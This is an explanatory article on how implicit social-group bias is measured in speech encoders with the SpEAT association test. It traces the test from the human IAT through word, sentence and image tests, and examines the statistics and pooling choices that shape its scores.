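# Implicit bias in speech models: testing audio representations for pleasant and unpleasant associations with social groups

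## Background: association tests for people, text and images

An association test measures whether a person or a machine-learning model links one social group more closely than another with pleasant things. The best-known version for people is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that psychologists introduced in 1998. From 2016 onwards, computer scientists replaced the reaction times with a score calculated from the numbers a model uses to represent words, and later sentences and images. *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases* (Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to speech with the Speech Embedding Association Test (SpEAT), in which recorded voices represent the social groups and the emotional tone of other recordings represents pleasantness. SpEAT takes its groups and its standard of comparison from the human tests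 and its score from the text tests, so it has some of the problems of both.

### The Implicit Association Test

In the race version of the IAT, a participant sorts words that appear one at a time on a screen by pressing a left-hand or right-hand key. In the first block, the words are first names, and the participant presses left for names typical of Black Americans and right for names typical of White Americans. In the second block, the participant presses left for pleasant words such as "happiness" and right for unpleasant words such as "suffering". The third block mixes the two tasks, so the left key is for Black names and pleasant words and the right key is for White names and unpleasant words. A longer fourth block repeats this. In the fifth block, the participant practises sorting the names alone with the sides swapped. The sixth and seventh blocks combine the tasks again, with White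 names and pleasant words on the left key and Black names and unpleasant words on the right.

The computer times every keypress in the combined blocks. A participant who associates "White" with "pleasant" will find the last two blocks easier than the third and fourth and finish them faster. The score, D, measures that difference in speed. The scoring procedure, which Bestelmeyer (2024) describes in *Regional accents*, discards responses slower than ten seconds or faster than 400 milliseconds and replaces the time for each wrong answer with the block's average time plus a penalty of 600 milliseconds. It then subtracts the average time under one pairing from the average under the other and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the participant's own times. The practice trials and the main trials each yield one such quotient, and D is the average of the two. Someone who averages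 900 milliseconds under one pairing and 750 under the other, with a standard deviation of 400, gets a D of about 0.38.

A D of zero means equal speed. A positive D means that the participant was faster when the first-named group shared a key with the pleasant words. Researchers choose which group to name first, and Slaughter and colleagues order their groups so that the human average is always positive. Three of their six human benchmarks come from picture tests that Nosek and colleagues published in 2007, with more than 20,000 participants each: 0.37 for European Americans over African Americans, 0.45 for abled over disabled people and 0.49 for young over old.

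D is a relative score. It cannot separate a person who dislikes one group from a person who likes both and likes one of them more. The word "implicit" also needs some care. Its early users took the test to reach attitudes of which people are unaware, but, as Bestelmeyer notes, participants turn out to be able to predict their own results. What remains, and what matters for the comparison with models, is that nobody asks the participant for an opinion about either group. (Psychologists still dispute how well D predicts behaviour.)

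An IAT can use any pair of opposites as its attributes. Tests with "career" and "family", for instance, measure a stereotype about men and women. The usual pair is pleasant and unpleasant, the two ends of what psychologists call valence. Joy has positive valence, while anger and sadness both have negative valence, even though they sound different. Slaughter and colleagues use valence because it is a primary dimension of emotion, shapes how people form attitudes, and leaves a strong signal in speech as well as in words. A valence test therefore measures something close to general liking. It may miss, or even reverse, a more specific prejudice, as the tests with voices illustrate.

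### Tests that use voices

Most IATs present groups through names or faces. A few use recordings, and these matter most here because listeners and speech models can be tested on the same material. Mitchell and colleagues (2011) used recordings of two women and two men, along with two female and two male synthetic voices from the text-to-speech software of the time. Every voice spoke the same 16 neutral phrases, such as "candle holder" and "cardboard box". Listeners associated female voices more strongly with pleasantness than male voices (a mean D of 0.31), and human voices more strongly than synthetic ones (0.33).

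An average like this can hide differences among listeners. According to *Alexa, Siri, Cortana*, a news item from IUPUI, the team's university, women implicitly preferred the female synthetic voices, while men showed no implicit preference. When asked directly, both sexes said they preferred the female voices and described them as warmer.

Pantos and Perkins (2012) compared a US accent with a Korean one. Two male actors of similar age read the same eight neutral phrases, each in his native accent. The researchers chose Korean because earlier work had found that Americans struggle to identify the accent, which should keep stereotypes about a particular country from affecting the result. The mean D was 0.32 in favour of the US accent. *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward Foreign-accented Speech* (Pantos, 2011), a dissertation on the same two accents, found a value of 0.33 among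 165 people. The participants then listened to two expert witnesses in a fictional malpractice trial and said whom they favoured. They favoured the Korean-accented witness on a sliding scale and on questions about how fair each outcome would be. They also leaned towards him when asked simply to choose between the two, but this result was not significant.

In a later chapter, *Applying the Implicit Association Test to language attitudes research*, Pantos takes this reversal as evidence that implicit and explicit attitudes are separate and come from separate mental processes. The data also fit a more mundane explanation, that people try especially hard to be fair when they know someone is recording their opinion of a foreigner.

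It is also unclear what an accent IAT measures. Roessel and colleagues (2018) tested four foreign accents and found negative associations with all of them. According to Bestelmeyer, this led them to suspect a basic reaction to non-native speech more than national stereotypes. Unfamiliar pronunciation takes effort to follow, and listeners may hold that effort against the speaker. If so, the D score for accents reflects partly this effort and only partly what people think of the group. Names and faces raise this problem much less.

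In a study of British accents, McKenzie and McNeill (2023) ran separate tests for status (words such as "educated") and social attractiveness (words such as "friendly") on a Northern and a Southern English speaker. Fryske Akademy's *Linguistic prejudice and attitude change in England* (2022), the abstract of a talk on the project, reports 306 participants for the status study and a contrast between the accents in a single vowel, the one in words like "bath". Northerners and Southerners each favoured their own accent on social attractiveness, but on status the Southerners favoured the Southern accent and the Northerners favoured neither. A group can therefore do well on liking and less well on competence, and a test of valence alone would measure only liking. Status associations seem to start early. Jeffries, Lawyer and colleagues found that 27 five-year-olds in Essex already associated the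 prestigious Southern standard with cleverness.

The other complication is that results depend on who is listening. Bestelmeyer recruited students from northwest Wales and southeast England, 111 in a first experiment and 148 in a second, and had them sort ten neutral words spoken by women from the two regions. Other listeners had assigned these recordings to the right region 93% of the time. The Welsh students favoured the Welsh accent and the English students the English one, by similar amounts, and the two groups' scores differed by about 1.7 standard deviations. Both groups heard the same recordings, so the difference can't be explained by one accent sounding nicer. The preference was larger on the IAT (an effect size of 0.84) than on a direct question (0.39), and the two measures correlated weakly, at 0.24. A human benchmark for an accent therefore applies to a particular population of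 listeners, and a different population might prefer the other accent.

In both British studies, participants heard the accents but read the attribute words. The speech version for models uses recordings for the attributes too, because a model that accepts only audio cannot process written words.

### From reaction times to word vectors

Language models have no reaction times to measure, so association tests for them use embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a word, an image or a recording. GloVe, a widely used collection of word embeddings from 2014, assigns 300 numbers to each word. Roughly speaking, its training procedure summarizes how each word relates to the words around it in a huge body of web text. Words that occur in similar surroundings therefore end up with similar lists.

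Each list can be pictured as an arrow from a common origin. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, because they differ only in length, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a similarity of 0. A single value means little by itself, and the association tests only compare values. For instance, they compare how much closer "Katie" is to "love" than to "murder" with the same difference for "Latisha".

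Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan built the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on this comparison in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017. WEAT measures how near embeddings are to each other, where the IAT measures how fast people respond, and it uses the psychologists' word lists. Its effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' average leaning towards the pleasant words, measured in standard deviations, and cannot exceed 2. The paper's 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan), compares the results for GloVe with the human results from 1998. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects, with a d of 1.50 for GloVe and 1.35 for people. For musical instruments over weapons, d was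 1.53 for GloVe and 1.66 for people, and for European American over African American names it was 1.41 for GloVe and 1.17 for people.

The human and GloVe effect sizes are not directly comparable. The human figures describe how consistently a few dozen people (26 for the names) differed in speed. GloVe has no participants, so the standard deviation in its d is calculated across words. As Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge, this gives the number an entirely different meaning. GloVe's 1.41 against the human 1.17 therefore does not show that GloVe is more prejudiced than the public. GloVe does reproduce the direction of the human result, and its result is also hard to attribute to chance.

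The same draft connects the word vectors to a field experiment published in 2004, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with White-sounding names were 50% more likely to get an interview. WEAT gave a d of 1.50 or 1.28 for the names in that experiment, depending on the list of pleasant words. This comparison assumes that nearness to pleasant words can stand in for an invitation to interview. The names carry the association in ordinary web text, but the test did not involve using software to screen applicants.

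The full set grew to ten tests, and *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) extended it to other languages. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT measures explicit and implicit bias jointly and neither of them correctly. This seems right, because web text contains both open hostility and habits of phrasing that the writers never noticed, and both affect the vectors. The mixture could matter, since the explicit and implicit attitudes of Pantos's listeners ran in opposite directions. For a model, "implicit" can mean only that the association is in its representations and that no one has asked it for a judgement.

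### Sentences, where the results weakened

GloVe stores one fixed vector per word. Later sentence encoders compute a new representation for each input, and many return a series of vectors whose length depends on the input. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore adapted the test. They placed each word in bland templates such as "This is Katie." and "There is love.", which gave the encoder a sentence with little meaning beyond the word itself. They also reduced each series of vectors to one, a step called pooling. For some encoders they averaged the vectors, for others they took the final one, and for BERT they used the vector of a special marker that represents the whole sentence. They applied the resulting Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) to seven encoders, the simplest of which averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence.

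The table gives their effect sizes for a harmless association and for the racial one, first with single words as input and then with sentences.

| Encoder | Flowers over insects, words | Flowers over insects, sentences | European over African American names, words | European over African American names, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 0.52 |
| InferSent | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
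| GenSen | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| ELMo | −0.03 | 0.42 | −0.40 | −0.38 |
| GPT | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| BERT | 0.22 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.05 |

The effect on the racial test falls from 1.41 for GloVe to about zero for BERT, but this may not mean that the newer models are less biased. With single words, the effect on the flower-insect test also falls, from 1.50 for GloVe to 0.22 for BERT, and there is no reason to think BERT learned less about the pleasantness of roses and cockroaches. Most of that drop must come from the measurement. The sentence results are less clear, because the newer encoders show a moderate preference for flowers but still no significant racial association.

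May and colleagues also found that similar tests could give very different results. A test that links men with mathematics and women with art should give similar results to one that links men with science and women with art, but for GPT the first gave a p-value of 0.89 and the second 0.0001. Three versions of the racial test, which differ only in their lists of names and words, gave p-values of 1, 0.97 and 0.0001 for ELMo on sentences. A researcher who ran only one version could have reported either a clear bias or none. The tests assume that an encoder represents a list of names as a coherent concept, and these results suggest that some encoders do not.

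May and colleagues offered two explanations. The templates may carry more meaning than they appear to, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure of likeness in these encoders. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) avoids the second problem by scoring associations with the probabilities that a model assigns to words in template sentences, using the WEAT word lists. May and colleagues also noted that a significant SEAT result is evidence of an association for the stimuli tested, but a null result is not evidence that the model is free of it. The same applies to SEAT's successors.

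### Images, and then speech

Steed and Caliskan (2021) adapted WEAT to image encoders with the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), which keeps WEAT's effect size but replaces the words with pictures. They found that image representations learned with unsupervised pre-training contain human-like biases, and suggested that these may come from what appears together in the training images. Using pictures adds a difficulty, because a photograph shows one insect against one background, while the word "insect" covers all insects. Any accidental difference between two sets of photographs can therefore be mistaken for a difference between the concepts. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) studied models that can place images and text in one shared space, which lets a researcher compare a face directly with a word. They reported that these models associate being American with being White, a stereotype that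 concerns belonging rather than valence.

A name in a WEAT list refers to a member of a group, whereas a speech recording comes from a member, and the words spoken may have nothing to do with the group. Slaughter and colleagues stress that their test concerns associations with how people speak, not with what anyone says about them.

The models are speech encoders, neural networks trained on large amounts of speech to turn a recording into embeddings that developers can reuse for other tasks, such as transcription or speaker recognition. Three of the four families that Slaughter and colleagues studied are self-supervised, meaning that they train on audio alone and the training task is derived from that audio. wav2vec 2.0 cuts a recording into short chunks, hides some of them and learns to pick each hidden chunk out of a set of decoys. HuBERT sorts snippets of sound into clusters by similarity,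 then learns to predict which cluster a snippet belongs to, and alternates between the two steps. WavLM follows HuBERT but mixes noise into a fifth of its training inputs without changing the target clusters, which makes it more robust.

Whisper, the fourth family, learns from recordings paired with transcripts, 680,000 hours of them in its multilingual version. Its encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the text. Slaughter and colleagues took their embeddings from the encoder. Training on transcripts does not require the encoder to discard information about the speaker's voice, and accent may well help it identify the words. Such training might still remove much of this information, and more than training on the sound itself would, because a transcript is the same whether a young or an old person speaks the words.

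None of these training procedures uses labels for race, age or emotion, but the models still retain information about the speaker, more in some layers than in others. In HuBERT and WavLM, later layers are more useful for transcription, while earlier layers also help identify who is speaking. Each layer produces a new vector for every fraction of a second of sound.

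## How a recording becomes an association score

SpEAT compares four sets of recordings. Two target sets represent the social groups, and two valence sets contain speech that listeners rated as very positive or very negative in tone. In the main tests of Slaughter and colleagues, each set holds about 60 recordings. The encoder turns each recording into thousands of vectors, pooling reduces these to one, and cosine similarity measures how close that vector is to the vectors of other recordings. The score d summarizes about 14,000 of these comparisons in a single number.

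### From sound to one vector

In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) used XLSR-53, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0. Each of the model's 24 layers produces 49 vectors per second of sound, and each vector contains 1,024 numbers. A ten-second recording therefore yields 490 vectors per layer, or about 12,000 in all.

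Cosine similarity can only compare lists of the same length, so SpEAT pools these vectors into one. It averages the vectors within each layer over time, then adds the resulting vectors together across layers. For XLSR-53, this would reduce about 12 million numbers to 1,024. The average ignores the order of the vectors, although each vector carries some information about the sounds around it.

The procedure comes from SEAT, the sentence version of the test. May and colleagues used it for only one of their seven encoders, ELMo, while Slaughter and colleagues applied it to all 16 of their speech encoders. The other SEAT methods keep a single layer, but developers who build on speech encoders often use every layer, so a bias in a layer those methods discard could still reach a working system.

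Adding or averaging the vectors from different layers makes sense only if each position in the vector means roughly the same thing in every layer. *Extracting speaker and emotion information from self-supervised speech models via channel-wise correlations* (2022) attributes this alignment to skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so each layer adjusts the previous vector instead of replacing it.

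Slaughter and colleagues add the layers together, but some researchers average them, as Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) do in *Emo-bias*, a study of gender bias in speech emotion recognition. The two methods give identical scores because cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction, and dividing the sum by the number of layers doesn't change its direction.

The layers do not contribute equally to the sum, however. If one layer's vector is (10, 0) and another's is (0, 1), their sum is (10, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the first and only 0.1 with the second. Real encoders can be far more lopsided. In layers 22 and 23 of XLSR-53, Rosina Fernandez and colleagues found a dimension with an average value of about 27,000 to 28,000. The largest averages in all the other layers add up to about 2,000, so a sum over all the layers would be nearly the same as a sum of those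 two.

Slaughter and colleagues did not test XLSR-53, but some of the 16 encoders they did test also have layers whose values differ greatly in size. According to *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024), the last layers of the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM have very small values compared with the other layers, so they contribute almost nothing to a sum. *Boosting Self-Supervised Embeddings for Speech Enhancement* (2022) omits the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 from its layer comparison because an earlier study had reported that they behave oddly. Rescaling every layer to a common size before adding would give them equal influence. The default SpEAT does not do this, so layers with larger values have more influence on the sum.

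### From vectors to d

Once every recording has one vector, the test calculates how much closer each target recording is to the pleasant set than to the unpleasant set. For a recording w, a pleasant set A and an unpleasant set B, this difference is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive s means that the recording is closer, on average, to the pleasant speech. The effect size then compares the two target groups, X and Y:

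d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A positive d means that group X leans more towards the pleasant set than group Y does.

A made-up example with two recordings per group shows the arithmetic.

| Recording | Average cosine with pleasant set | Average cosine with unpleasant set | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| X2 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
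| Y1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Y2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −0.02 |

The mean of s is 0.03 for group X and −0.01 for group Y, a gap of 0.04. The mean of all four values is 0.01, and they deviate from it by 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. The squares of these deviations add up to 0.002. Dividing by three, one fewer than the number of values, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.0258. The effect size d is 0.04 divided by 0.0258, or about 1.55.

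If every s were divided by ten, giving 0.004, 0.002, 0 and −0.002, the gap and the standard deviation would both shrink by a factor of ten, and d would still be 1.55. A large d can therefore come from tiny differences in similarity. Adding 0.05 to each of the original values also leaves d unchanged, although all four recordings would then be closer to the pleasant set than to the unpleasant one. Like the IAT's D, d is only a relative score.

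Standardizing still helps when comparing encoders. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows that the largest s a model can produce depends on how far apart its pleasant and unpleasant embeddings lie on average. An s of 0.04 could therefore be large for an encoder that barely separates the two sets but small for one that separates them widely. Dividing by the standard deviation puts different encoders on one scale, but it hides the size of the original differences.

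### Reading the size of d

For groups of equal size, d cannot exceed 2. It reaches 2 when all recordings in group X share one value of s and all recordings in group Y share a lower one. The overall mean is then halfway between the two values, so every recording deviates from it by half the gap. The standard deviation is therefore also half the gap, and dividing the gap by it gives 2. Any variation within a group raises the standard deviation and lowers d.

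Schröder and colleagues prove this limit for a standard deviation that divides by the number of values. The example uses the sample standard deviation, which lowers the limit slightly, to 1.73 for four recordings and 1.99 for 120. The example's 1.55 is therefore close to its limit. The limit is higher when the groups differ in size, and is 2.5 if one group has four times as many recordings as the other.

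Slaughter and colleagues mention the statistician Jacob Cohen's labels for his own effect size, also called d, which are small for 0.2, medium for 0.5 and large for 0.8. These labels don't carry over exactly, because Cohen divided the gap by the variation within the groups, while SpEAT, like the IAT's D, divides it by the variation among all the values together, which includes the gap itself. If c is Cohen's effect size and the groups are equal in size, the SpEAT value is roughly c ÷ √(1 + c²/4). Cohen's three thresholds become about 0.20, 0.49 and 0.74, so the correction is small. The difference grows for larger effects, and the example's 1.55 corresponds to a Cohen's d of 2.83.

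A more serious obstacle to using the labels is that d in SpEAT depends on how much the recordings vary, and researchers choose the recordings. Schröder and colleagues point out that less variation within the groups gives a larger d, even if the groups were already completely separate. In their test of job titles in the text model DistilBERT, one selection of titles separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female jobs more clearly than another but had a lower effect size. In speech, an encoder's representations of sixty people reading the same paragraph are probably more alike than its representations of sixty people talking freely. The reading test could then give a larger d for the same gap between groups, which makes it risky to rank social groups by their scores.

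A d near zero is also hard to interpret. If the values of s are 0.04 and −0.04 in both group X and group Y, d is zero even though every recording is closer to either pleasant or unpleasant speech. A test of race could miss an association this way if the encoder placed women of one group and men of the other near pleasant speech. *The SAME score* (2022) therefore warns that low effect sizes do not guarantee low bias. If all the values of s are identical, d is undefined because the standard deviation is zero.

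### Could the gap be chance?

A gap between two small sets of recordings can arise by chance, so researchers check it with a permutation test. They pool the target recordings, ignore which group each came from, and split them in half in every possible way. For each split, they add up the values of s in each half and subtract the second total from the first. The p-value is the share of splits that give a result at least as large as the result for the actual groups.

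With four recordings there are six ways to choose the first half:

| First half | Second half | Difference between totals |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 (the real groups) | Y1, Y2 | 0.08 |
| X1, Y1 | X2, Y2 | 0.04 |
| X1, Y2 | X2, Y1 | 0.00 |
| X2, Y1 | X1, Y2 | 0.00 |
| X2, Y2 | X1, Y1 | −0.04 |
| Y1, Y2 | X1, X2 | −0.08 |

Only the real grouping reaches 0.08, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17, the lowest value possible with two recordings per group. With four per group the minimum is 1/70, so a test needs at least five per group, where the minimum is 1/252, to be able to pass the threshold of 0.01 that Slaughter and colleagues used.

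The printed formulas usually count only divisions that give a strictly larger difference than the real one. Applied literally to the example, they would give p = 0, which can't be right for four recordings because the real grouping is one of the six possible divisions and has to be counted.

The test is one-sided. It measures whether group X is more strongly associated with the pleasant set than group Y is, so a strong association in the opposite direction produces a p-value close to 1. This is why ELMo had a p-value of 1 on one of the racial tests, where its effect size was negative. Slaughter and colleagues always use the group that people favour as group X, so their tests cannot give a significant result for an encoder that associates the other group more strongly with pleasantness.

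With 60 recordings per group, there are about 10³⁵ possible divisions, so researchers draw a random sample of them. May and colleagues drew enough to report p-values down to 0.00001. The example's d of 1.55 is nowhere near significant, but with 60 recordings per group, a d of about 0.42 is enough for a p-value of 0.01 by the usual normal approximation. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* also notes, for text models, that a large effect size does not guarantee significance.

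Slaughter and colleagues ran 96 tests, one for each combination of 16 encoders and six pairs of groups, and 63 were significant at 0.01. With that many tests, a few could pass by luck. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, 46 remained. (They estimated the uncertainty of d itself separately, with a bootstrap.)

The permutation test does not account for two kinds of uncertainty. It shuffles the target recordings but not the valence sets, so it does not show whether other pleasant and unpleasant recordings would give the same result. It also treats every recording as independent, but the 60 recordings per group in the disability test come from a database with only eight speakers who have a speech impairment and seven who do not. An encoder that responded to quirks of one or two voices could produce a significant result without associating anything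 with disability.

### How pooling changes the verdict

Slaughter and colleagues checked how far their results depend on the two pooling steps. They replaced the average over time with the smallest or largest value in each dimension. They replaced the sum over layers with the minimum or maximum across layers, or with a single layer. The table gives the percentage of the 96 tests with a positive d, which indicates a bias towards the group that people favour on average.

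| Layers used | Mean over time | Minimum over time | Maximum over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all layers | 82 (default) | 66 | 66 |
| Minimum across layers | 72 | 66 | 56 |
| Maximum across layers | 70 | 71 | 68 |
| First layer | 52 | 61 | 47 |
| Second layer | 69 | 80 | 70 |
| Layer a quarter of the way up | 80 | 77 | 82 |
| Median layer | 92 | 74 | 69 |
| Layer three quarters of the way up | 88 | 65 | 65 |
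| Second-to-last layer | 76 | 64 | 68 |
| Last layer | 73 | 57 | 59 |

In 29 of the 30 combinations, more than half of the scores are positive, so the general tendency does not depend on the default, though its strength does. The same encoders and recordings match the human direction in 92% of tests with the median layer but in only 47% with the maximum over the first layer, which is about chance level. The average over time usually produces more agreement than the extremes. A plausible reason is that a maximum can come from a single instant of a recording, such as a cough or a loud consonant.

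The test is meant to establish agreement with people, so a researcher who chooses the median layer because it maximizes that agreement has assumed the answer. The default pooling method is less open to this objection, since it came from earlier work on text and does not give the highest agreement. Because results differ between layers, the claim "this encoder favours younger speakers" is incomplete without the pooling method.

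Developers who train an emotion recognizer on top of a speech encoder usually combine the encoder's layers using weights learned in training. Lin and colleagues trained such recognizers for 15 encoders on six emotion datasets. They then ran SpEAT for women and men twice, once with a plain average over layers and once with the weights learned from each dataset. The learned weights are closer to what a working system uses.

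| Encoder | d with plain average | d with learned weights, range over six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 1.43 | 1.43 to 1.48 |
| HuBERT | 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.03 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| data2vec | 0.45 | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large Robust | 0.29 | 0.76 to 0.89 |

As with WavLM and HuBERT, the scores of most of the 15 encoders barely change. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the measurement is stable. It is for most encoders, but the score for wav2vec 2.0 Large Robust roughly triples, from a small effect to a large one by Cohen's labels. They do not explain this exception. One possible cause is a layer with unusually large values, which dominates the plain average but which the learned weights shrink. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* suggests that such weights both even out the numerical scale of the layers and pick out the useful ones.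 If so, the same thing could happen with any encoder whose layers differ greatly in scale.

The formula for d in *Emo-bias* uses sums over the target groups where SpEAT uses means. With 60 recordings per group, sums would make every score 60 times larger. The reported values all lie between 0.29 and 1.77, within d's limit of 2, so Lin and colleagues evidently calculated means.

### What a single number hides

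Even after the pooling method is chosen, quite different patterns of association can produce the same d. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) proposes reporting three levels of results. Level 1 is the usual d. Level 2 gives a separate effect size for each target group, measuring whether that group is closer to the pleasant or the unpleasant set. Its permutation test shuffles the attributes instead of the targets. Level 3 lists the average cosine similarities and their standard deviations.

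They recalculated the ten original WEAT tests on the GloVe word vectors this way. The d of 1.53 for musical instruments over weapons reflects both a pleasant association with instruments and an unpleasant one with weapons, as the separate effect sizes are 1.15 and −0.59. The d of 1.21 for young people's names over old people's names looks similar, but the separate effect sizes are 1.09 and 0.94, so GloVe associates both sets of names with pleasant words, and the young ones somewhat more.

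Of the ten tests, only instruments against weapons and flowers against insects show one group leaning toward pleasant words and the other toward unpleasant words, and none of the tests on social groups does. In two of the three racial tests, neither group leans significantly toward pleasant or unpleasant words, and the African American names have average similarities close to zero with both. Wolfe and colleagues suspect that these names were too rare in the training text. This suggests more varied training data as a remedy, which differs from the remedy for an active association with unpleasantness.

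Level 3 shows that a large d can come from small differences in average similarity. In the test that pairs mathematics and the arts with men and women, d is 1.05. Mathematics has an average similarity of 0.10 with male words and 0.09 with female words, while the arts have 0.23 with male words and 0.24 with female words.

In CLIP, an image-and-text model, pictures of White and Black people gave a d of 1.05 in favour of White people when the pleasant and unpleasant words stood alone. When Wolfe and colleagues put each word into the phrase "a picture that brings to mind", d became −1.20. In both versions, the pictures of both groups were closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones. A small change in the relative distances was enough to reverse a large and significant score.

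The published SpEAT scores are Level 1 results. A positive score for young over old speakers could mean that an encoder places old voices near unpleasant speech, or that it places both groups near pleasant speech, with young voices nearer. A reader who sees only d will probably assume the first.

Wolfe and colleagues want to keep d. They regard its sensitivity to small differences as an advantage and note that its results often agree with those of human tests. For speech, d has the further advantage that comparing groups cancels any pull they share. A paragraph read aloud in a flat voice may sound closer to acted sadness than to acted joy, whoever reads it, and this would pull every target recording towards the unpleasant set. A separate effect size for each group would include that pull and make it look like prejudice. Level 2 scores for speech would therefore need a neutral comparison.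 *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) recommends one for words, after finding that some words were close to neutral attributes as well as stereotypical ones.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their simplest proof uses a test with one target word on each side. The standard deviation of the two words' association values is always half the gap between them, so the effect size d is always 2 or −2, however small the gap. They could then get whichever result they wanted by choosing the attribute words. The test rates "door" as more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "woman" and "man", with a score of 2 both times.

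They also report p-values of zero for these results and call them highly significant. This part of the objection goes too far, because two words allow only two arrangements, and p cannot be lower than 1/2 if the real one is counted. The zeros come from the strict inequality in the printed formula. With 60 recordings per group, d is also no longer automatically at its maximum. But the concern about the choice of attributes remains, because adding target recordings does not make the valence sets more representative.

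Their other proof applies less to speech. In embeddings such as GloVe, the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is. Cosine similarity divides by length, so a word with no bias in the training text scores zero only if the two attribute words are equally common. The proof relies on how GloVe and similar methods compress a table of word counts, which speech encoders do not do.

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA) as a replacement. It takes pairs such as "man" and "woman", finds the main direction in which the members of the pairs differ, and measures how far a word's vector extends in that direction, without dividing by the vector's length. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) describes RIPA as theoretically more robust but uses WEAT, mainly because WEAT is the most common measure. A similar method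 would suit speech, since the same actor can record the same sentence in a pleasant and an unpleasant tone. But the mathematical justification for RIPA covers only embeddings like GloVe's.

Schröder and colleagues take a more moderate view. They consider d useful for confirming that an association exists, as long as it is reported with its p-value, but unreliable as a measure of how strong the association is. That seems a fair rule for SpEAT too. The sign of a significant d is evidence about the recordings in the test, but a difference between 0.6 and 0.9 may depend more on how varied those recordings are than on the strength of the association.

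### When cosine similarity misleads

The score assumes that cosine similarity captures likeness. That assumption appears to fail in the smallest GPT-2 text model, where Wolfe and colleagues found that nearly all the average similarities lie between 0.97 and 0.99, whatever the words. In that model, the flower-insect test gives a d of 0.42, which is not significant, and the instrument-weapon test gives a slightly negative one. In the largest GPT-2, the similarities spread between about 0.2 and 0.5, and the same two tests give 1.65 and 0.95.

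This crowding is called anisotropy. The vectors fill a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, so even unrelated inputs get similar vectors. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found it in speech encoders too. They compared random pairs of vectors from wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, and the average similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer of every model, whereas evenly spread vectors would average about zero. But *Investigating Pre-trained Audio Encoders in the Low-Resource Condition* (2023) reports that Whisper largely avoids the anisotropy of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM.

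Crowding alone should have little effect on d. If all vectors share one large, fixed component, every similarity rises by about the same amount. The subtraction in s removes most of that increase, and dividing by the standard deviation compensates for the narrower range. Components that are both large and variable, such as the outsized dimensions in the upper layers of XLSR-53, are a bigger problem because they can dominate every comparison. If one of these dimensions varied with loudness or background noise, d would vary with it too.

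Rosina Fernandez and colleagues tested whether similarities in XLSR-53 are still usable despite these dimensions. They took 30 Spanish words, each in ten recorded sentences, and mixed these 300 sentences with 700 others. They used each of the 300 spoken words as a search query and ranked all 1,000 sentences by cosine similarity, with an algorithm that allows for differences in speaking speed. Among the top five results, 69% contained the word, compared with 28% when the search used a conventional description of the sound. The search worked even in the last layers, where the similarities hardly vary.

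So small differences in cosine similarity can be meaningful in a speech encoder. But in this experiment they carried information about words, and the method compared recordings moment by moment without pooling them. SpEAT needs the pooled vectors to reflect the speaker's tone. One way to check this would be to use happy and angry recordings from a second collection of acted speech as the target groups, as tests of text models do with flowers and insects. If an encoder failed this check, its scores for groups of people would not be usable either.

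## Choosing recordings to stand for groups and for pleasantness

Replacing words with recordings changes what an association test measures, especially for pleasantness. Text tests use words for good and bad things, such as "love" and "murder", whereas SpEAT uses neutral sentences that actors read in different emotional tones. For example, an actor can make "I knew it would happen", a sentence from a British collection of acted speech, sound delighted or bitter.

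A positive SpEAT score therefore means that the encoder represents one group's voices as more similar to voices that express positive emotion. It does not directly mean that anyone regards the group more highly, since people can distrust someone who sounds cheerful.

### Two senses of valence

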